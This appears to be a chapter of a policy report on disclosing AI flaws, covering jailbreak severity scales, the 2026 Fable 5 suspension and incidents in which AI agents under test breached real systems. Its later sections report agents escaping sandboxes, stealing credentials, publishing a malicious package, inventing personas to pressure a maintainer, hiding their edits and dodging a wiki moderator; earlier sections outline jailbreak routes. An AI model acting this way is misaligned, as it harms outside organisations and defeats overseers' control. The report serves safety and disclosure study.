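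The value of secrecy also depends on how easily attackers can find another jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If that is right, keeping one jailbreak secret may achieve little. That is a reason to improve the safeguards quickly, but it hardly justifies publishing a working prompt.

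Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones, and suspect that the reason is government pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. But stricter secrecy about biology may be reasonable even without that pressure, because developers can repair a program when a jailbreak reveals a weakness in it, while protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer.

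Strict terms can also drive away the people a company wants to hear from. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to keep quiet even if OpenAI rejected their reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, where attackers can read them as soon as the developers do.

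### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Decisions about secrecy and urgency would be easier if companies agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

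- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

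Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the flaw let attackers take over a great many servers. The jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it worked only for that flaw, and high for ease of weaponisation if it needed only a single simple prompt. Its discoverability would depend on who else knew about it. Even if the total was low, assessors could raise the level because the flaw was new, critical and hard to find.

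If the same jailbreak made a model find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because security scanners already detect it. The jailbreak would be CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's other examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while an example of a database attack like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

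The Amazon finding shows why the choice of assessor matters. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Several less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities, so the capability gain on the draft scale would be about zero. The comparison is sensible, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its model back into public use. An independent assessor should be able to repeat the tests.

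Under the discoverability criterion, a secret technique that took a specialist months to find scores zero, while a public one gets the full score, so researchers can raise a jailbreak's severity rating by publishing it. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a company could use it to argue that a flaw is minor until someone publishes it.

The CJS scale also has no criterion for how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes a score out of ten for a bug bounty that covers several companies' models. Up to four points depend on how widely a jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works on only one of ten models from five companies gets 0.65 of those points, while one that works on all ten gets four. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, though the CJS scale is better for judging what an attacker gains.

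### Fable 5 reports, FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne that covers only cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme pays nothing, so it suits people who want credit for their work better than those who need the income.

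FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, lets people report AI flaws without relying on one company's programme. Researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Princeton, built it to send reports directly to CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies, helps arrange fixes and an embargo, and publishes an advisory afterwards. Because a company doesn't control publication, it can't suppress a report by ignoring it.

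This would have suited the ChatGPT Apps study, since CERT/CC could have approached OpenAI after the out-of-scope ruling and warned other companies building similar platforms. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and neither it nor CERT/CC can force an AI company to cooperate. CERT/CC's experience is in software, so it would need outside specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

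The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how quickly each fixed its flaws. Its collection of working jailbreaks would make it an attractive target for thieves, so it should store only what it needs to verify a report and delete harmful answers after grading.

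### How much to publish

*Full publication* includes the method, any code and enough detail for others to repeat the test. Other researchers can then check the result, and developers can look for the same mistake in their own products. Full publication is defensible once a fix protects everyone affected, or if the details give attackers nothing new. The travel team could publish everything once the company had fixed the permission check and the team had retested it. A prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon may never be safe to publish in full.

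*Partial publication* describes the flaw and its effects but leaves out the prompts, code or names that an attacker would need. It is usually the best choice when the operator refuses to act or a fix is incomplete, because it warns users without publishing a working attack. Readers have to trust the researchers, though an independent expert could check the withheld material and confirm the result.

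0DIN publishes some jailbreaks without the full prompts. On one page, it gives test scores for eight models from five companies but reserves the full prompts for customers. The public can see that the technique affects several companies' products, while protection against misuse depends partly on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers.

*Delayed publication* suits ordinary security flaws with a fix on the way. It needs a set date, because otherwise the flaw could stay secret indefinitely. If attackers start using the flaw during the delay, the tester and the operator should warn users immediately and hold back only the technical details.

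*Aggregate publication* gives only summary figures, such as the number of serious jailbreaks and the average time each company took to fix them. It is defensible when even a partial description could help someone cause mass harm. It can also protect small developers. Suppose a study finds that 40 of 500 small chatbots leak data, and half of the 40 developers never answer. Publishing their names would give attackers a list of unprotected targets, while the platform's operator could still see from the 8% figure that it has a problem. But users of the 40 bots wouldn't know they were at risk, so the researchers should also ask the operator to warn those users or disable the bots.

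The choice is harder if the travel company never answers. If the team says nothing, customers remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, but publishing the full details would show burglars how to get the itineraries. The team could wait until its deadline, ask CERT/CC to try contacting the company, and then publish a warning that the chatbot may reveal bookings, without explaining how. That warning would still tell attackers where to look, but customers could stop using the chatbot, ask the company to delete their old bookings and complain to a privacy regulator, which the company would find harder to ignore than the researchers.

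## Does open testing by outsiders make deployed AI safer?

Coordinated disclosure makes sense only if outsiders' tests do more good than harm. Under *open testing*, anyone may test a live platform within published rules and eventually publish the results. Under *restricted testing*, the operator or a government chooses the testers, who must usually keep their findings confidential. Many operators use both. People disagree most about how to test the most capable models, whose failures could do the most damage.

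### The case for open testing

A company has a reason to play down serious flaws in its own product, because they could delay a release or frighten customers. If it hires testers, it can pick people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Independent outsiders have no such reason to play a flaw down, although they may exaggerate it to get attention.

A large and varied group also tries things that a few specialists don't. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon had got past one safeguard by asking the model to fix faulty code. The earlier testers may have seen similar answers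 and judged them harmless, so they didn't necessarily miss anything. But a few experts looking for elaborate attacks can easily overlook such an ordinary request.

Open testing also covers the product as people use it. Bekos and colleagues found 21 chat platforms sending conversation titles to trackers. The fault lay in the web pages around the models, so testing the models alone could not have revealed it.

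Published results help buyers and regulators too. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't compare their safety if every test is confidential, and a regulator who sees only the operator's summary can't tell how hard the testers tried. Publication also lets other researchers repeat a test, which sometimes shows that an alarming result was wrong.

### The case for restricted testing

An attacker can use a published jailbreak on the day it appears, while the operator needs time to build and test a defence. Techniques can also keep working on later models. 0DIN reports that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. Some of the eleven may not have been public, since 0DIN keeps some prompts for its customers, and the count doesn't show how harmful the answers were. Supporters and critics of open testing can still both cite the figure. Publishing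 a technique may help attackers against future models, but a developer that releases a model without blocking known techniques also seems to need outside pressure.

Some flaws have no quick fix. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. AI Village, a group that has run two public events for attacking AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes the weakness in *On Fable and Export Controls* as a fundamental limitation of language models. If the operator can't fully fix a flaw, publishing it may help attackers for years.

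Operators can also look for attacks without inviting outsiders. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5's customers for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. This reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and a company can investigate only what it detects through monitoring.

Finally, live tests burden users and operators. One careful tester may do little harm to the volunteer's bus bot, but a hundred could use up her monthly budget many times over. This is a good reason to limit tests of small services, but a much weaker reason to limit tests of a company with hundreds of millions of users, whose defences against jailbreaks may burden the public more than the tests do.

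### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, a model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. On 9 June it released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5 refuses many requests about hacking, and separate classifiers block others. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block some probably harmless requests, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier without getting dangerous help from the model.

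Outsiders soon claimed to have broken these safeguards. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had done so with several AI agents, and he published what he described as the model's hidden instructions. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that his examples proved a real jailbreak of the core safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had got round the restriction on cyberattacks.

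Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service. Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, who describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, to check for security problems in open-source code with known vulnerabilities and in new code with vulnerabilities the researchers had planted. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts that test the repairs.

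These scripts may include the exploit code that Anthropic mentions, because a script can test a fix by attempting the attack the fix is meant to stop.

### The suspension and the return

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name them.

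On Friday, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the United States had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

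Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern, so the public learned the reasons mostly from what officials said later. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Another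 official said that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

Several parts of the story are in dispute, often because the accounts come from unnamed people on opposing sides.

| Disputed point | One account | Another account |
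|---|---|---|
| Why Jassy told the government | He mentioned the flaw on a call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent (Herrera and Nolan) | The government had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett) |
| How much warning Anthropic got | Officials spent hours asking it to act (Nolan) | It got 90 minutes and no details of the threat (Axios) |
| Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw | Sacks says Amodei refused (Albergotti) | Anthropic says the government had misunderstood a narrow finding (Anthropic) |
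| Whether a China-linked group had used Mythos | A source says officials suspected this (Albergotti) | Anthropic says officials never raised it during the talks (Albergotti) |

Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused contract terms that let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Critics have reason to suspect a political motive given that history, but it doesn't prove one.

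### The experts' objections

Moussouris objected that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is everyday defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at defence. The new classifier raises more false alarms, which partly supports her objection.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which more than 100 security specialists signed. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones that American export controls can't restrict, could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they said, had therefore taken good tools from defenders without stopping attackers. The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but they wanted any rules to be based on scientific evaluation and to give companies time to fix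 flaws.

In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos told Hendrix (2026) that Amazon got Fable 5 only to find individual vulnerabilities and write individual demonstrations. He contrasted this with Mythos, which can work for hours through something as large as the Linux kernel, find many flaws and write complete attacks that combine them. Stamos didn't blame the researchers, because a company that hosts a model shares responsibility for its security and would normally run such tests.

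Critics also objected to the procedure. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress never designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, criticises the administration for making policy ad hoc.

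The experts' technical case is convincing but rests on limited evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had chosen to show her. Most signatories of the letter had to rely on other people's descriptions of it. The comparison with eight other models also came from Anthropic.

Officials could answer that how quickly a safeguard had failed mattered more than the demonstration itself. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's finding convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow. This is a reasonable worry about a model built on Mythos, but it supports an urgent investigation better than an immediate ban. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi says the supposed jailbreak was not one, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, because a government needs to be able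 to demand this in an emergency.

### What reporting can lead to

Amazon followed the usual order by telling the operator first. Once it had also told the government, neither Amazon nor Anthropic could control what happened next. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the government acted against only one developer. It is unclear whether Jassy expected this.

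A researcher who reports to a government should therefore assume that the readers may act within a day and may not be specialists. The researcher should compare the result with what older and freely available models can do, and state plainly what the test did not achieve. They should also estimate how long a fix would take, so that officials have an alternative to withdrawing the product. Amazon's researchers tested other models, but the public can't tell how clearly they explained the comparison or whether officials considered it.

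A flaw reported only to the company may now reach the government too. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Researchers who would rather keep a finding between themselves and the company can ask about this before sending it.

The suspension could discourage people from reporting. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Researchers might also hesitate if a report could take away a tool they and their colleagues depend on. Nobody seems to have measured whether reports fell afterwards. The episode also made reporting easier in some ways, because Anthropic opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor its main reporting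 channels around the clock.

None of this justifies keeping quiet about a serious flaw. Operators can't fix flaws they don't know about, and they have less time to respond if they first learn of a jailbreak from an attack.

### How fast flaws are fixed

Open testing is easier to defend if operators repair flaws quickly. Moltbook took less than three hours and Anthropic less than three weeks, but OpenAI still had not removed the undocumented app settings at least seven weeks after they were reported.

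These cases differ too much to establish a typical repair time. Moltbook only had to change some database settings, while OpenAI had ruled the report it received out of scope. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry because the government had taken its best models off the market. There appear to be no systematic figures from 2025 or 2026 on how long AI companies take to fix jailbreaks, or on whether they act faster when the researcher plans to publish.

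Even if companies reported repair times, it would be hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. If 1% of attempts got past Anthropic's new classifier, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The answer might be too vague to use, and Anthropic's monitoring might notice the repetition. But companies that report repair times should also report the share of attempts that still succeed.

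### Whether attackers would find the flaws anyway

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only if attackers don't find it on their own, and some evidence suggests that they often would. Jameson O'Reilly discovered Moltbook's exposed keys independently of Wiz, and 0DIN had eleven working jailbreaks on the day Fable 5 came out. Amazon's request to fix some code needed no special knowledge, and many programmers would have typed something similar without meaning to test anything.

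Nolan writes that the news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. If true, this would be the most direct evidence of attackers finding a flaw on their own. But Albergotti's Semafor article says only that the group was suspected of having accessed Mythos, and that it was unclear how. Neither account gives enough evidence to count this as a rediscovery.

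None of these cases shows how often two people find the same jailbreak. Companies with bug bounties could estimate this from the duplicate reports they receive and publish the figure without revealing any technique. Until they do, it seems safe to assume that keeping a jailbreak secret achieves little if it is simple and more if it takes a specialist months to develop.

### Whether invited testers stay independent

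Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to get access to Mythos. It still reported the flaw to the government, even though this hurt Anthropic considerably. So close ties don't always keep a tester quiet. But Amazon is much larger and doesn't need Anthropic's permission to speak, unlike a small firm hoping for its next testing contract.

Moussouris publicly criticised the Commerce Department's decision even though she serves on one of its advisory committees, which suggests she was willing to annoy powerful people. But Anthropic had selected her, and readers can't know whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the report. The company could have addressed this doubt by letting several experts read it, including some chosen by its critics.

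A proper test of independence would give the same model to invited and uninvited testers and compare the flaws each group reported and the severity ratings it gave them. No such study from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

### How severe the worst outcome is

In the Fable 5 case, the demonstrated harm was small. The researchers used vulnerabilities that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so they gained no new way into anyone's system from the model. No account of the suspension names a victim.

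The possible harm was much larger, because a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities could help attackers find flaws that experts had missed for decades. Using those abilities on a large scale is expensive, which would stop most amateurs but not a government. Stamos says the security company Palo Alto Networks spent around a million dollars running Mythos on its own code.

Comparing a model with its rivals doesn't fully answer the question either. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to infect a test machine with ransomware. If he did, a jailbroken Fable 5 could be no worse than other models and still be dangerous.

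Past incidents can't establish how much weight to give a disaster that hasn't happened. The most sensible approach is to base restrictions on the harm a flaw could enable. For a travel chatbot that leaks bookings, the benefits of open testing are much greater than the risks. Restrictions are easier to justify for techniques that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, but even then they need to cover only the dangerous details.

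### Vetted access

Vetted access gives selected people a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic's programme for Mythos, Project Glasswing, started with 12 American technology and financial firms, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. About 40 more American software companies followed. The government later approved a list of 111 other organisations that Anthropic had submitted, many of them abroad. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. If the groups don't overlap, a little over 200 organisations had access or were due to get it.

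Vetted testers can learn things that the public can't. Amazon's researchers had access to Mythos, so they could compare Fable 5 with a less guarded model. Someone with access only to Fable 5 can't tell whether an answer comes close to the limit of the model's abilities. Vetted access also gives organisations that protect important systems time to repair them before attackers have a similar model.

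In a members-only program such as Glasswing, the public has to trust both the company's choice of members and what those members report. Critics and small developers are likely to be left out. Glasswing's members also received Mythos mainly to test their own software, so their membership doesn't show that anyone has independently tested Mythos itself.

Expanding the list lets in more kinds of tester but makes leaks more likely. The government suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list had ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post reported that the dispute damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable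 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside an AI company but answers to an outside organisation. She can examine unreleased models, records of earlier attacks and staff discussions about how serious a flaw is. In June 2026, such an evaluator could have repeated Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models, so officials would not have had to rely on the word of a company with so much at stake.

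The company will want to protect its trade secrets and its customers' data, so the public learns only what the evaluator can publish under her contract. She may also become reluctant to criticise people she works with every day. Her position is stronger if the outside organisation pays her, the company can't end the arrangement early, and she is allowed to publish a summary that the company can check for secrets but not rewrite.

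After the suspension, Anthropic promised that its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators before a major release. The staff can save time by explaining how the safeguards work, but they could also steer the evaluators towards the strongest safeguards. The evaluators should therefore run some tests without Anthropic's staff. The EU's code of practice gives evaluators more freedom to speak, since companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against them for what they publish.

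### Government tests with unpublished methods

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The order explicitly avoids a licensing system, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Ten days later, the government imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was licensing in all but name. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the testing framework by its deadline.

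The government doesn't plan to publish the details of its testing framework. Semafor reports that officials discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and are asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and a Semafor column acknowledges that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. But the column argues that the government doesn't yet have much to hide, because companies know far more about AI safety than it does. On this view, the tests mainly give the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which it has good reason to keep private.

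Keeping the exact test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them without making it safer. The case for secrecy is weaker for the kinds of ability tested, the level that counts as dangerous and the consequences of reaching it. Schools publish a syllabus and a pass mark without giving away the exam. Publishing these details about AI tests would tell attackers very little and would show developers what standard they had to meet.

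The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and, according to a source close to Anthropic, did not object to the launch. Three days later, it treated the model as a threat to national security. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have since tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the suspended model had failed to meet one or officials had changed their minds. Independent researchers also can't see which weaknesses the government has already looked for, so they may repeat its tests and leave other weaknesses unchecked.

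## Who answers for an automated test that reaches someone else's system?

Developers and governments test models before release partly to protect the public. In 2026, several tests of AI agents harmed outsiders anyway, because the agents attacked or altered systems whose owners had never offered them for testing.

### How a test leaves its scope

A test's *scope* is the list of systems it may touch. A good written scope also states which methods the tester may use and when the test ends. For the two-account test, the scope would be the travel chatbot and the team's own accounts. The model supplier's servers and every other customer's account would be outside it.

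A fixed script stays in scope if its author gave it the right addresses. It can still do damage there, as the scan that crashed Dovecot did, but it can't choose a new target. If the travel chatbot refuses to show the second booking, the script records the refusal and stops.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. It receives a goal instead of a list of steps, and chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. Suppose the team told an agent with internet access to find out whether strangers can see a booking. If the chatbot refused, the agent might search public code for an employee's password and log in with it, although nobody had planned that step.

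### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out, exchanged findings on an improvised message board, and looked for solutions on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

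According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

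According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked their requests for help analysing the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff used a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

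Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

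The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer, but they kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Difficult tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted an approval without the authority to give one.

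### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six involved test environments from a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

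In four runs, Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

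The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 acknowledged this in its written reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, partly because it took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. The research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging because the research model was the newest, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

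The earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it, because only one run in about 23,500 led to a breach. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

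Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, calls for some caution because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files attached. AISI found that no harm resulted, but admits that in several cases this was only because people were vigilant.

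AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had implied that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary before.

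### Edits to public wikis

OpenAI agents working on web research tasks took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents.

As Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the posts began on 24 May, and a human moderator started deleting them on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to share answers with each other. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

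Outside researchers published these findings on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The next day the company acknowledged the incident and said such cases needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The researchers then said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

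Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the episode closely resembled the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so earlier disclosure might have helped others. The agents' edits stopped on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, though the run may just have ended. If Willison is right, somebody at OpenAI may have known more than two weeks before that attack that agents were writing to strangers' websites.

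### When the victims heard

| Case | Agents active | Tester found out | Tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one could not yet be reached |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publishing its report |
| DSEwiki | May–July | Weeks before 4 September | No notice reported |

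OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, to give notice after identifying its incidents, although its models had copied working credentials. The Belgian law that protects researchers would have required notice within 24 hours. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

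Notice should also go to other people testing the same model. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July and had found Mythos 5's breach by the next day. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, mostly using the same model with open internet access. Neither organisation's account mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI in those two days. But OpenAI had already published its disclosure on 21 July, and AISI could have reconsidered internet access then.

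### Dividing the responsibility

The organization that orders a test should be mainly responsible to anyone the test harms, because it decides whether the test happens and which safeguards to switch off, and it gets the results. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was also the developer and ran the test environment. ExploitGym's makers had no part in running the test, so they bear little or no responsibility for the intrusion.

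A contractor is responsible for what it builds, and Irregular could have checked whether its fictional company's name belonged to a real website. Anthropic could have checked for internet access itself before telling its models there was none, and either company could have monitored the logs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. That is also the right approach towards the victims, who shouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The two companies can divide the cost, preferably under a contract that specifies who checks what.

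When another body runs the test, the developer still has to share what it knows about the model's behaviour. AISI chose to allow internet access, but it relied on Anthropic and OpenAI to supply models with their filters off, and those companies were better placed to know how the models had behaved elsewhere.

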